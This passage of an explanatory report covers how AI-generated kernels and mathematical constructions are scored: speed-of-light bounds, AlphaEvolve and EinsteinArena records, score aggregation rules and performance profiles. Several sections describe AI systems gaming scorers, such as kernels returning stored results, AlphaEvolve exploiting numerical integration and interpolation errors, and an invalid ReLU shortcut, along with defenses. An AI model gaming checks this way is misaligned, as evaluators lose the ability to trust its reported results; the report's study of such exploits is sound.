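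The bound matters more for newer results. By 11 November 2026, Amazon's kernels had mean scores of 0.823 on single operations, 0.819 on combined operations and 0.910 on the low-precision problems. A single kernel with a score of 0.82 has closed about 78 percent of the gap. According to Qu and colleagues, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on single and combined operations and 38 times as fast on the low-precision problems.

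Because the score has a ceiling, no single result can dominate an average. Amazon's largest speedup over the baseline was 1,062x, but that kernel's score could be no higher than 1. Kernels with small speedups were also further from the bound on average, with a mean score of 0.61 on the 21 problems where the speedup was below 1.5, compared with 0.86 on the others. Plain matrix multiplications and complete network layers had the most theoretical room for improvement. It is unclear from the scores whether the agents missed faster designs or the bounds are looser for these problems.

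### When a kernel is faster than the bound

In the example with a bound of 50 and a baseline of 100, a kernel measured at 40 would score 1.25. No correct kernel could be that fast if the bound and the timing were right. NVIDIA therefore reviews the bound in such cases and inspects the kernel for reward hacking, such as returning stored results. Lin and colleagues say the benchmark invalidates results that cheating has pushed beyond what a B200 can do.

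The test catches only cheating that pushes the time below the bound. If a legitimate kernel would take ten times the bound, a cheating one could run five times as fast and still pass. A loose bound therefore makes cheating harder to detect and also makes legitimate kernels look worse.

A kernel can also beat a bound without cheating if the bound rests on a wrong model of the task. *SOL-ExecBench* acknowledges that its tool looks only at the dimensions of the arrays and ignores the numbers in them. If every row of an input is the same, a kernel can process one row and copy the result, while the bound includes the work for every row. In the extreme case of the three KernelBench programs that always output zero, a kernel can correctly return zeros, but a bound based on dimensions would still count the matrix multiplications. Such a shortcut is legitimate if every permitted input has the property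 it relies on, but it is a fault if only the test inputs do.

Rearranging a computation can have the same effect, whatever the values are. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices and then applying the result to a vector takes about a billion multiplications. Applying the second matrix to the vector, and then the first matrix to the result, takes two million and gives the same answer apart from rounding. A bound that counts the operations in the slower program would be far too high.

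Huang and colleagues looked for savings of this kind in a DeepSeek model's attention layer, which multiplies four arrays. Multiplying them in the best order took about half as many operations as multiplying from left to right. A bound is a true ceiling only if its author counts the operations in the best method, and that method may not be known.

The hardware model must also match the test machine. NVIDIA computes the bounds for a fixed clock speed and times entries at 1,500 MHz, while Amazon's B200s ran at up to 1,965 MHz. A kernel limited by arithmetic could run up to 31 percent faster on Amazon's machines, and a very good one could appear to break the bound.

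### CANN Bench

*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, July 2026) introduced a similar benchmark for Huawei's Ascend 910B2, a chip for AI workloads. The benchmark has 53 operators, such as softmax and matrix multiplication, and 1,060 public test cases. Its performance score uses the same formula as SOL-ExecBench's, but the bound comes from a more detailed model of the chip.

The model has six units that work at the same time, rather than one rate for arithmetic and one for memory. One unit multiplies matrices, one handles other arithmetic, and four move data. For a given way of dividing up the work, the busiest unit determines the shortest possible time. If that unit needs 6 microseconds, for example, the kernel needs at least 6. Another division might lower the minimum to 5. The bound is the lowest such minimum over all the divisions that fit in the chip's fast memory. Data movement was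 the limiting factor in 63 percent of the test cases.

Gao and colleagues claim that no real implementation can beat this bound. That holds only if their search includes the best way of dividing up the work and their operation counts apply to the best algorithm. They are more cautious in their rules, which list a modeling error among the possible reasons for a score above 1.

The two benchmarks seem to treat scores above 1 differently. Qu and colleagues think, based on their results, that NVIDIA's site caps each workload's score at 1. CANN Bench leaves these scores uncapped and flags them for review. The formula is not always well-defined above 1, although Gao and colleagues say it is. With a bound of 80 and a baseline of 100, a measured time of 70 scores 2, 61 scores 20, and 60 would require dividing by zero. One faulty measurement could therefore dominate a total until somebody reviewed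 it.

As with other normalized scores, noise matters more when the two reference points are close together. If the bound is 99 and the baseline is 100, a kernel that takes 101 scores 0.33, while one that matches the baseline scores 0.5. NVIDIA considers a problem solved when the baseline gets that close to the bound, and stops evaluating new entries for it. Gao and colleagues describe no such rule.

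CANN Bench's main score gives an operator 20 points if the code compiles, up to 30 for correct results and up to 50 for performance. A kernel that is correct on every case and matches the baseline gets 75, and a correct but extremely slow one still gets about 50. These totals are not comparable with SOL scores multiplied by 100.

Gao and colleagues also don't make clear which program a CANN Bench kernel has to match to earn half the performance points. They describe the baseline in one place as standard PyTorch running on the Ascend chip and in another as the operator's implementation inside CANN, Huawei's software. The two could be the same if PyTorch calls CANN's version. They report no results for AI agents, so the paper doesn't show how close AI-written kernels come to the chip's limits.

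## Mathematical constructions scored against the best known value

Many bounds in mathematics are too far from every known solution to serve as a maximum score. In the 11-dimensional kissing problem, for example, at most 868 spheres can touch the central one, but nobody has placed more than 604. For such problems, evaluators compare a new solution with the best published result, called the best known value.

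Open problems are attractive as tests because a model can't have memorized a solution that nobody has found. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes a benchmark of open problems in which deterministic programs check candidate solutions.

### Objects that a short program can check

The contestant submits the finished object, so the scorer doesn't need to know how anyone found it.

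| Problem | Submission | Feasibility check | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set | a list of points | no three are in a line | most points |
| Kissing number | a list of sphere centers | no two spheres overlap | most spheres |
| Circle packing | 26 centers and radii | circles stay inside a unit square and don't overlap | largest sum of radii |
| Matrix multiplication | a list of formulas | the formulas give the correct product | fewest multiplications |

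In the cap set problem, each coordinate is 0, 1 or 2, and lines wrap around the edges of the grid. Three different points are in a line if their values in each coordinate add up to a multiple of 3. In two dimensions, (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set because no three of them are in a line. Adding (2,2) would put three points in a line: (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2). In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points and about 7 million lines. A computer can check a set almost instantly, but it can't try all 2⁶⁵⁶¹ sets.

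Multiplying two 4×4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of entries. A scheme with fewer multiplications adds up entries within each matrix, multiplies the sums in pairs and combines the products. The scorer checks the scheme by expanding its formulas and comparing 4,096 coefficients with the correct ones.

### How FunSearch and AlphaEvolve work

FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), both from Google DeepMind, look for a program that builds a good object:

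1. A person writes the scorer and a simple starting program.
2. The system selects some of the best programs so far and shows them to a language model.
3. The model writes a modified program.
4. The new program runs and builds an object.
5. The scorer checks the object and computes its score.
6. The system stores the program with its score and returns to step 2.

For cap sets, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, kept most of the program fixed. The fixed part goes through the points in order of priority and keeps each one that isn't on a line with two points it has already kept. The model edits only the function that assigns the priorities, so every result is a valid cap set and the edits affect only its size.

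*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that searching among programs can help because many of the best objects are highly regular and can be described by a short program, while many mediocre objects have no short description.

FunSearch evolves a function of up to 10 or 20 lines, uses millions of model samples, and needs a test that takes at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and can spend hours testing a program.

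AlphaEvolve usually runs in what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode, where each program is a search method. The program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to a language model can then produce a program that runs millions of fast trials. In another mode, the program must be able to build an object of any given size, and its score is an average over several sizes.

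The score used during the search can differ from the real objective. A count of spheres gives the search little guidance, because it doesn't distinguish a nearly valid arrangement from one that is far from valid. Georgiev and colleagues therefore fixed the number of spheres and had AlphaEvolve minimize their overlap. For example, two spheres of radius 1 whose centers are 1.9 apart add a penalty of 0.1. An arrangement is valid when the total penalty is zero.

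Georgiev and colleagues say that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had left out of their own specifications.

### Four records and what became of them

| Problem | Earlier record | FunSearch or AlphaEvolve | Latest value | Proven bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap set in dimension 8 | 496 | 512 | 512 | at most 1,008 |
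| Kissing number in dimension 11 | 592 | 593 | 604 | at most 868 |
| 26 circles in a unit square | 2.634 | 2.635 | 2.63598 | at most 2.877 |
| Multiplications for 4×4 matrices | 49 | 48 | 48 | at least 34 |

Google DeepMind (2023) presented FunSearch's results as the first discoveries made with language models on open problems in the mathematical sciences. Its 512-point cap set in eight dimensions still seems to be the record. A simple upper bound is 9 × 112 = 1,008 points, because eight-dimensional space consists of nine six-dimensional slices, each of which can contain at most 112 points of a cap set.

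The kissing record in dimension 11 was 582 for about 40 years, until Mikhail Ganzhinov raised it to 592 in a 2022 preprint. AlphaEvolve added one sphere in 2025, which reduced the optimality gap from 46.6 to 46.4 percent. The next improvement came from EinsteinArena, a website where AI agents post solutions to open problems and build on each other's work. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on the site reached 594 and further work by agents raised the record to 604.

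The circle-packing problem places 26 circles, which can differ in size, in a unit square. Their total area can't exceed the square's, so the sum of their radii is at most √(26/π), or about 2.877. AlphaEvolve's published packing used rounded-down values but still improved the best known sum in the third decimal place. Two other teams then refined the packing, and a short new AlphaEvolve run beat their results. Bianchi and colleagues list the record as 2.635983085, which no agent on EinsteinArena had improved by May 2026.

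*GigaEvo* (2025), which describes an open-source system, reports 2.636 and says this slightly surpasses AlphaEvolve's 2.635. But AlphaEvolve's later packing scored 2.635983085, which also rounds to 2.636, so GigaEvo's packing may be no better.

Volker Strassen found in 1969 how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a scheme with 48, but it used complex numbers. Dumas and Pernet then converted it to a scheme with only rational numbers in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). An earlier scheme needs 47 but works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) still uses 48.

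The word "non-commutative" in these titles matters, because a different method from 1968 also uses 48 multiplications. Shmuel Winograd's method relies on the identity:

x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂

The last two products each involve only one of the matrices, so a program can compute them once and reuse them. This takes 8 multiplications for each matrix and 32 for the rest. The identity requires x₂y₂ to equal y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but generally not of matrices.

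AlphaEvolve's scheme doesn't need that assumption, so its "entries" can be blocks of a larger matrix. Applying it five times this way to multiply 1,024-by-1,024 matrices takes about 10 percent fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. The record of 48 is therefore new only if schemes that need the assumption are excluded; otherwise it is decades old.

### Results on 67 problems

In November 2025, Georgiev and colleagues reported AlphaEvolve's results on 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. They included the failures, even on problems they had tried only briefly. They say AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. An exact count would depend on the counting rule, since one "problem" covers dozens of packings and another is whether a conjecture has a counterexample.

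| Problem | Best value in the literature | AlphaEvolve | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (smaller is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 | beat |
| Difference-basis constant (smaller is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 | beat |
| Energy of 282 electrons on a sphere (smaller is better) | 37,147.2944 | 37,147.2944 | matched |
| Smallest distance among 200 points on a sphere (larger is better) | 0.26099 | 0.26082 | missed |
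| Longest ±1 sequence with discrepancy 2 (larger is better) | 1,160 | 380 | missed |

Expert help affected several of these results. AlphaEvolve couldn't improve the difference-basis constant until the researchers gave it code for a known construction. In the discrepancy problem, the goal is to find the longest sequence of +1s and −1s in which the sums over evenly spaced terms stay between −2 and 2. The longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. AlphaEvolve reached 200 alone and 380 after a hint about the kind of sequence to try.

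On another problem, AlphaEvolve did much better once the researchers told it that a smaller construction was possible. A published record gives later systems the same kind of hint, so it is easier to match than to set. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, reports that an open-source system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 problems.

A system can also match an old result by recalling it. For a classical inequality whose best function is the bell curve, AlphaEvolve proposed a bell curve within two iterations, which Georgiev and colleagues attribute to the language model recognizing the problem. They hid the context of some other problems, and on one of these AlphaEvolve scored 0.938, below the 0.9926 that mathematicians had reached long before.

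In one problem, the task is to split the factorial N! into N factors and make the smallest as large as possible. AlphaEvolve improved on the benchmark program for 20 values of N. Other researchers later computed the exact answers, and 10 of the 20 solutions were optimal.

AlphaEvolve found no counterexample to several famous conjectures. This isn't necessarily a failure, since the conjectures may be true.

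### How candidates exploited the scorers

Some of AlphaEvolve's best scores were impossible values caused by numerical error. In the first problem the team tried, the scorer estimated integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could submit any function. It eventually submitted highly irregular functions for which the estimates were badly wrong. The researchers later avoided this on similar problems by allowing only functions made of flat steps of a fixed width.

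A scorer has the same weakness if it tests a condition at only some points. For example, x² − x + 0.2 is positive at every whole number, but it is −0.05 at x = 0.5. A scorer that tests only whole numbers would accept it as positive everywhere.

A more subtle exploit occurred in the problem of finding the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for every possible share of connections. AlphaEvolve submitted 100 networks, each giving one point on a graph. The scorer joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimize. But the true boundary bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through values that no network can achieve. AlphaEvolve chose points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible.

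The team noticed the error because AlphaEvolve's area was smaller than the optimum mathematicians had already proved. They then replaced the scorer's straight lines with limits that provably follow from each network, and the search converged to the correct curve. An open problem may have no known optimum to reveal such an error.

Georgiev and colleagues blocked other exploits in advance. In a search for cylinders that all touch each other, a solution could have exploited rounding errors by using nearly parallel cylinders that touch extremely far away. The scorer therefore required every contact to be inside a fixed cube.

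### Exact arithmetic and interval checks

Rounding can make a scorer reject a valid construction. Twelve spheres can touch a central sphere in three dimensions if their centers lie in the directions with one zero and two entries of 1 or −1, such as (1,1,0) and (1,0,1). To place each center at distance 1 from the origin, a program divides by √2, which it has to round. The computed distance between two neighboring centers may then be 0.9999999999999999 instead of 1. A scorer would reject this arrangement unless it allowed some tolerance, but too much tolerance would let it accept spheres that overlap.

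Using whole numbers avoids the problem. Each of the 12 original vectors has a squared length of 2, and the squared distance between any two is at least 2. The centers are therefore at least as far from each other as from the origin, so their directions are at least 60 degrees apart and the spheres don't overlap. According to *GigaEvo*, AlphaEvolve also used whole-number vectors for its kissing configurations.

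The agents on EinsteinArena used the same idea for their 594 spheres. They first reduced the overlap measure from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. By then, most inner products, which measure the angles between vectors, were very close to whole numbers. One agent rounded them to exact values and obtained a provably valid arrangement. Ordinary computer arithmetic was not precise enough for this problem, so the site's operators had to upgrade the scorer to 80 digits.

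Interval arithmetic is useful when coordinates have no simple exact form. The program replaces each number with a range that must contain it and always rounds the ends outward. If two sphere centers must be at least 2 apart and the computed range is 2.0000001 to 2.0000003, the check proves that they are. A range from 1.9999999 to 2.0000001 is inconclusive, and more digits won't help if the spheres touch exactly. In a packing of 26 circles, reducing each radius by 0.000000001 leaves gaps that the check can confirm and lowers the sum of the radii by only 0.000000026.

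Exact checks take longer, so a search can use a fast approximate scorer and run the exact one only on the best candidates. Some reported improvements still lack a proof. Georgiev and colleagues searched for spherical designs, which are sets of points whose averages match those of the whole sphere, and accepted any candidate with an error below 10⁻⁸. Several were smaller than the best known designs, but the team left the proof that exact designs exist nearby to future work.

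### Records that were already known

The scorer can confirm that an object is valid, but someone still has to find the best earlier result. AlphaEvolve's original report included a new upper bound of 0.3521 for a constant in an uncertainty principle, which limits how concentrated a function and its frequencies can both be. The previous bound it cited, from an older paper, was 0.353. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that other mathematicians had reached 0.32831 and had announced an unpublished bound of 0.3102. AlphaEvolve later reached 0.3216 with a different method, which is still above 0.3102.

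Bianchi and colleagues claim that EinsteinArena has produced 11 results better than any previous human or AI solution. At least three of them don't fit that description:

- For 50 points on a sphere, the new smallest distance is 0.5134721. Georgiev and colleagues had already listed 0.513472085 from the literature, which rounds to the same number.
- On a problem based on the prime number theorem, the score rose from 0.92129 to 0.99490. The theorem itself says the exact value is 1, and Bianchi and colleagues mention elsewhere that people had much better solutions.
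- On the network problem, mathematicians had proved the exact curve, so a better score is only a closer approximation to a known answer.

In all three cases, the agents improved on the earlier AlphaEvolve result that the table uses for comparison, but that result wasn't the best known value.

### What a gain in the score is worth

Genuine records also differ greatly in importance. The Erdős minimum overlap problem is to find how small the largest overlap between two functions can be. AlphaEvolve lowered the best known value from 0.380927 to 0.380924, and three other systems then reached 0.380876, 0.380871 and 0.380868. Together, the four records closed only about 3 percent of the original gap to the proven lower bound of 0.379005.

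On another problem, part of the progress came from using functions with more steps. AlphaEvolve's best function had 50,000 steps and scored 0.961. Georgiev and colleagues predicted that more steps would improve the score, and an agent on EinsteinArena later reached 0.9626 with 400,000. To limit trivial gains, EinsteinArena requires a new leader to improve the score by a minimum amount set for each problem.

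A record may also be easy to beat because few people have tried. Published tables of kissing numbers traditionally skipped dimensions 49 to 63. In September 2026, *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues) claimed records in 19 dimensions, seven of them between 49 and 55. Two months later, *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* claimed an improvement in all 13 dimensions. One idea can produce all 13 records because the construction uses a shared set of lines, and adding a single line to that set improves every bound.

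Dimension 12 has been much harder. *GigaEvo* describes an attempt to beat the record of 840 there, and *Structure of kissing arrangements in R^12* (2026) still calls dimension 12 a remarkable exception to recent progress in other dimensions.

A construction is more valuable when mathematicians can learn something general from it. In a problem about sums of random variables, AlphaEvolve improved one bound only in the eighth decimal place. But its solutions to many versions of the problem resembled bell curves, which led Terence Tao, a coauthor of the study, to a theorem about a family of cases. Patterns also helped with the kissing number in dimension 11, where an agent found that all the arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres shared 496 vectors. This led to the arrangement of 604.

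The size of an improvement is a poor guide to how much anyone has learned from it. In dimension 49, Yang and colleagues added 16 spheres to an arrangement of more than 52 million. In dimension 25 they added only one, but they had to find a way to move a layer of 552 spheres without changing the distances between them.

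## Combining scores across instances

A packing of 26 circles has one score, but a contest program or a solver runs on dozens or even thousands of instances. Evaluators must combine these scores into a single result, and the rule they choose can affect which program or solver ranks first.

Most rules for combining scores are absolute, relative, or rank-based. An absolute rule adds up the raw scores. A relative rule divides each score by the best score or a reference score on the same instance and adds up the results. A rank-based rule ranks the entrants on each instance and adds up their ranks.

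In this example, three entrants solve three instances and higher scores are better:

| Entrant | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Total | Relative score | Sum of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 1,020 | 2.0 | 7 |
| B | 900 | 18 | 18 | 936 | 2.7 | 6 |
| C | 600 | 20 | 20 | 640 | 2.6 | 5 |

A has the highest total because nearly all the points come from instance 1. B has the highest relative score because it gets 90 percent of the best score on every instance. C has the best (lowest) sum of places because it comes first on two of the three instances.

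If the scores are dollars saved, A saves the most money and the total is the right measure. If instance 1 has higher scores only because its author made it larger, the total mostly measures performance on that one instance, and a relative rule is fairer. Ranks are useful when the size of a lead has little meaning, but many real improvements don't change them. For example, C could raise its score on instance 1 from 600 to 899 without gaining a place.

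### How a losing entrant can change the winner

Suppose a fourth entrant, D, scores 2,000 on instance 1 but only 1 on each of the others. This doubles the best score on instance 1, so everyone else's relative score there halves.

| Entrant | Relative score without D | Relative score with D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| B | 2.70 | 2.25 |
| C | 2.60 | 2.30 |
| D | – | 1.10 |

B loses 0.45 points and C loses only 0.30, so C overtakes B even though neither changed its program. D changes who wins even though it comes last. Economists who study voting call this dependence on irrelevant alternatives.

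Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three candidates, any rule for combining voters' rankings must let one voter decide everything, sometimes override a unanimous preference, or sometimes let the other candidates affect how two candidates compare. If each instance counts as a voter and each AI system as a candidate, an organizer would want to avoid the first two, so any acceptable rank-based rule will sometimes let other systems' results affect how two systems compare.

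For example, suppose that instead of D, two weak entrants join A, B and C. They score 700 and 800 on instance 1, and both score 1 on the other instances. C falls from third to fifth on instance 1, which raises its sum of places to 7. B wins because its sum is still 6.

Adding raw scores avoids the problem because each total depends only on the entrant's own results. A relative rule also avoids it if the reference scores are fixed in advance, like the expert references in normalized scores. If the reference for instance 1 were fixed at 1,000, D would get 2 points on that instance, and B would stay ahead of C. But one extreme result could dominate the total, as with normalized scores.

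### AtCoder's three scoring rules

AtCoder has used rules from all three families. In ahc006, the food-delivery contest, a submission's score is the sum of its raw scores on 100 instances. This works well because every instance has 1,000 orders from the same random generator, so no instance is worth far more than another. The *Introduction to Heuristics Contest*, which uses a scheduling problem, also sums scores over 50 instances.

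AtCoder's contest ahc016 used a relative rule. The program had to send numbers as graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them, and noise corrupted each graph on the way. Each instance specified how many different numbers the graphs had to represent and how much noise there was. The program chose a graph size from 4 to 100 points, and smaller graphs were better.

An instance with few numbers and little noise allows much smaller graphs than a difficult one, so raw scores probably differ a lot between instances for reasons contestants can't control. Imajuku and colleagues explain that AtCoder divided each score by the highest score any participant achieved on the same instance. In ahc017, where lower scores are better, it divided the lowest score by the contestant's, so a contestant who scored 50 on an instance where the best score was 40 got 0.8.

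The contest ahc025, "Balancing by Balance", ranked programs on each instance. Contestants had to divide items of unknown weight into groups of nearly equal weight, and could learn about the weights only by comparing items on a balance scale. A relative rule could have been harsh, because if one program happened to get an imbalance of 1 on an instance where two others got 50 and 100, those two would earn only 0.02 and 0.01. With ranks, they come second and third.

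AtCoder's *Clarifications* for ahc025 says that the organizers mistakenly calculated the rank scores with a coefficient of 10⁸ instead of 10⁹. They left the mistake in place after confirming that it didn't affect the final ranking. Multiplying every score by the same number can change the order only through rounding.

### How invalid outputs count

In ahc006, one invalid output sets the whole submission's score to zero. The penalty was much milder in another AtCoder contest, which used relative scoring. According to its *Clarifications*, a submission that failed on some instances had an absolute score of 0 on the submissions page, but the standings still counted its relative scores on the other instances.

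This difference affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a change improves a program's scores by 5 percent but gives it a 1 percent chance of failing on each instance. If a failure zeroes only that instance's score, the expected total score rises by about 4 percent. If a single failure zeroes the total, the program has only a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of scoring anything on a set of 100 instances.

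Human contestants in ahc006 could recover from a zero because AtCoder counted each person's best submission and ran no further test after the contest. An AI system in ALE-Bench can test its code on public instances, but it can make only one final submission per problem. The strict rule is therefore riskier for the AI system than it was for the human contestants.

When ALE-Bench adds an AI system to a past contest with relative or rank-based scoring, it recalculates the scores of all the human contestants on every instance. Like D, the AI system can then change the order of the people around it. Other AI systems can't affect its result, because the calculation includes only that system and the human contestants. ALE-Bench then converts the system's rank into AtCoder performance, which it averages over the problems.

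### Averages of speedups

Kernel benchmarks usually combine speedups with a mean, and the choice of mean can make the same program look fast or slow. Suppose a new program cuts one task from 0.4 to 0.1 seconds, a speedup of 4, but takes 200 seconds instead of 100 on a second task, a speedup of 0.5.

| Summary | Calculation | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (4 + 0.5) / 2 | 2.25 | How much more work gets done if the new program spends equal time on each task? |
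| Geometric mean | √(4 × 0.5) | 1.41 | By what factor does speed typically change, if a doubling and a halving cancel out? |
| Harmonic mean | 2 / (1/4 + 1/0.5) | 0.89 | How much faster is the whole job if both tasks used to take equally long? |
| Shifted geometric mean | 23.8 / 36.1 | 0.66 | By what factor does running time typically change, if fractions of a second hardly matter? |
| Ratio of total times | 100.4 / 200.1 | 0.50 | How much faster is this particular pair of tasks? |

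The shifted geometric mean, which is common in solver benchmarks, is calculated from times instead of speedups. The evaluator adds a constant to every time, takes the geometric mean and subtracts the constant again. With a shift of 10 seconds, the old program's times of 0.4 and 100 seconds give a mean of √(10.4 × 110) − 10 = 23.8 seconds, and the new program's times of 0.1 and 200 seconds give √(10.1 × 210) − 10 = 36.1 seconds. The 0.3 seconds saved on the first task have little effect on the mean, even though they represent a speedup of 4.

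The arithmetic mean of speedups has a serious fault, which is that the choice of baseline can change which program appears faster. If a new program's speedups over an old one are 4 and 0.5 on two instances, their arithmetic mean is 2.25. If the evaluator makes the new program the baseline instead, the old program's speedups are 0.25 and 2, with an arithmetic mean of 1.125. Each program therefore appears faster than the other on average. The geometric means are 1.41 and 0.71, which are consistent because they are reciprocals. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, therefore recommended the geometric mean for results that are relative to a baseline.

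Smith (1988), in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number*, replied that the geometric mean is consistent but "consistently wrong". In his view, one computer is faster than another if it finishes the same set of programs in less time, and the geometric mean doesn't follow total time. He took an example from Fleming and Wallace's paper in which one program accounts for 60 percent of the workload and another for 40 percent:

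| Processor | Time for program 1 | Time for program 2 | Weighted arithmetic mean | Weighted geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 40 | 28 | 26.4 |
| Y | 10 | 80 | 38 | 23.0 |
| Z | 40 | 20 | 32 | 30.3 |

Processor Y takes the most time on average but has the best geometric mean. Smith recommends adding up the times before comparing the total with a baseline.

He also showed that averaging speeds can be even more misleading. Suppose two programs each perform 100 million operations. One computer takes 1 second for the first program and 1,000 seconds for the second, so its average speed is about 50 million operations per second. Another takes 20 seconds for each and averages 5 million. The first computer appears ten times as fast, although it takes 25 times as long to finish both programs. The harmonic mean of the speeds gives the right answer because it equals total operations divided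 by total time when the programs perform the same number of operations.

Smith is right when the tasks and their running times match what a user will run. In many benchmarks they don't, because the benchmark designers chose the input sizes for other reasons. Scaling Intelligence Lab lengthened KernelBench's ReLU task to make the timing more reliable, which would have increased the task's share of the total running time more than 500-fold. The geometric mean gives every task the same weight regardless of its length, so it is a sensible default for ranking programs on such a benchmark. However, a user can't learn from it how much time a program will save.

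The choice of mean matters most when speedups vary widely. For speedups of 1 and 2, the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 1.5, 1.41 and 1.33. For speedups of 1 and 1,000, they are 500.5, 31.6 and 2.0. The harmonic mean can't exceed 2 here, because making one of two equally long tasks infinitely fast only halves the total time.

AlgoTune, a 2025 benchmark in which models speed up existing numerical programs, reports the harmonic mean of the speedups, which limits the effect of a single very large one. For example, GPT-5.5's invalid ReLU shortcut on KernelBench had a speedup of 374. If the other 99 kernels at its level had only matched the baseline, the arithmetic mean would have been 4.73, the geometric mean 1.06 and the harmonic mean 1.01.

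A single very slow program can sharply lower the harmonic mean of the speedups. If 99 kernels run as fast as the baseline and one takes 100 times as long, the arithmetic mean is 0.99 and the geometric mean is 0.95, but the harmonic mean is 0.50. An evaluator can avoid this by counting every speedup below 1 as 1, on the assumption that users would keep the old program if the new one were slower.

### Unsolved instances

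A program that fails has no running time to average. Suppose three solvers, P, Q and R, try five problems with a time limit of 300 seconds:

| Problem | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 s | 4 s | 1 s |
| 2 | 20 s | 10 s | 2 s |
| 3 | 30 s | 15 s | 5 s |
| 4 | 10 s | 20 s | 60 s |
| 5 | 50 s | 200 s | unsolved |

One option is to drop problem 5, since not every solver finished it. Q then has the best average, at 12.25 seconds, and P and R tie at 17 seconds. Dropping it gives P no credit for being the fastest on the hardest problem and doesn't penalize R for failing it. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles* (2002), point out that dropping such problems biases the results against the most reliable solvers. Zhang and colleagues' KernelBench averages have a related flaw, because they leave out the tasks that a model failed.

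Another option is to penalize unsolved instances. PAR-2, the penalized average running time used in the SAT Competition, counts each one as twice the time limit, so R's failure counts as 600 seconds. P averages 23.6 seconds, Q 49.8 and R 133.6, so P is now first and R is last.

Under PAR-2, a solver's score doesn't depend on its rivals, and solving one more problem improves it far more than saving a few seconds. But the penalty is arbitrary, as Dolan and Moré note about penalties in general. In this example, R's average is 5.7 times P's. If the time limit had been 3,000 seconds and R had still failed, its average would have been 51 times P's with the same measured times. Under the SAT Competition's limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that needs 4,999 seconds for a problem scores 4,999 on it, while one that needs 5,001 scores 10,000.

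### Performance profiles

Dolan and Moré proposed a graph that includes failures without a penalty. For each problem, the evaluator divides a solver's time by the fastest time that any solver in the comparison achieved:

ratio = solver's time / fastest time on that problem

The fastest time on each problem is also the virtual best solver's time. The performance profile then gives, for every factor τ, the share of problems that the solver finished within τ times the fastest time:

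ρ(τ) = (number of problems with ratio ≤ τ) / (number of all problems)

An unsolved problem never counts toward the numerator but stays in the denominator. On the five problems above, P's ratios are 8, 10, 6, 1 and 1, while Q's are 4, 5, 3, 2 and 4. R's are 1, 1, 1 and 6, plus the failure. This gives the following profile:

| Factor τ | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
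| 3 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| 4 | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| 5 | 40% | 100% | 60% |
| 6 | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| 8 | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The graph has τ on the horizontal axis and the percentages on the vertical axis. Each solver's line is a staircase that rises from left to right. Its height at τ = 1 is the share of problems on which the solver was fastest, and its final height is the share it solved at all. R is fastest most often, but its line never rises above 80 percent. Q is never the fastest, but it always finishes within five times the fastest time.

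Dolan and Moré found similar trade-offs among real solvers on a set of control and estimation problems. LOQO was the fastest on about 61 percent of them. LOQO and MINOS each solved about 70 percent within four times the fastest solver's time. SNOPT was the fastest less often than either, but it solved more than 90 percent given enough time. A single average would not have shown this trade-off between speed and reliability.

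They also proved that changing the results on one problem moves a profile by at most one divided by the number of problems. That limit is 20 percentage points in the five-problem example and about 0.4 points on the 240 instances of MIPLIB.

Researchers had drawn graphs similar to performance profiles before 2002, but *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) credits Dolan and Moré with making them mainstream. *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles* (2026) still counts them among the most widely adopted tools in continuous optimization. It also mentions accuracy profiles, which researchers mostly use when every solver has the same fixed budget of scorer calls.

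### Why a profile can mislead about second place

At τ = 1, P seems clearly better than Q, by 40 percent to 0. But Q is faster than P on three of the five problems. Q gets no credit for them because R is faster still. Removing R gives a different profile:

| Factor τ | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 2 | 100% | 80% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

Q now leads at τ = 1. With R in the comparison, Q also reaches 100 percent at τ = 5, well before P does, although P reaches it first when R is left out.

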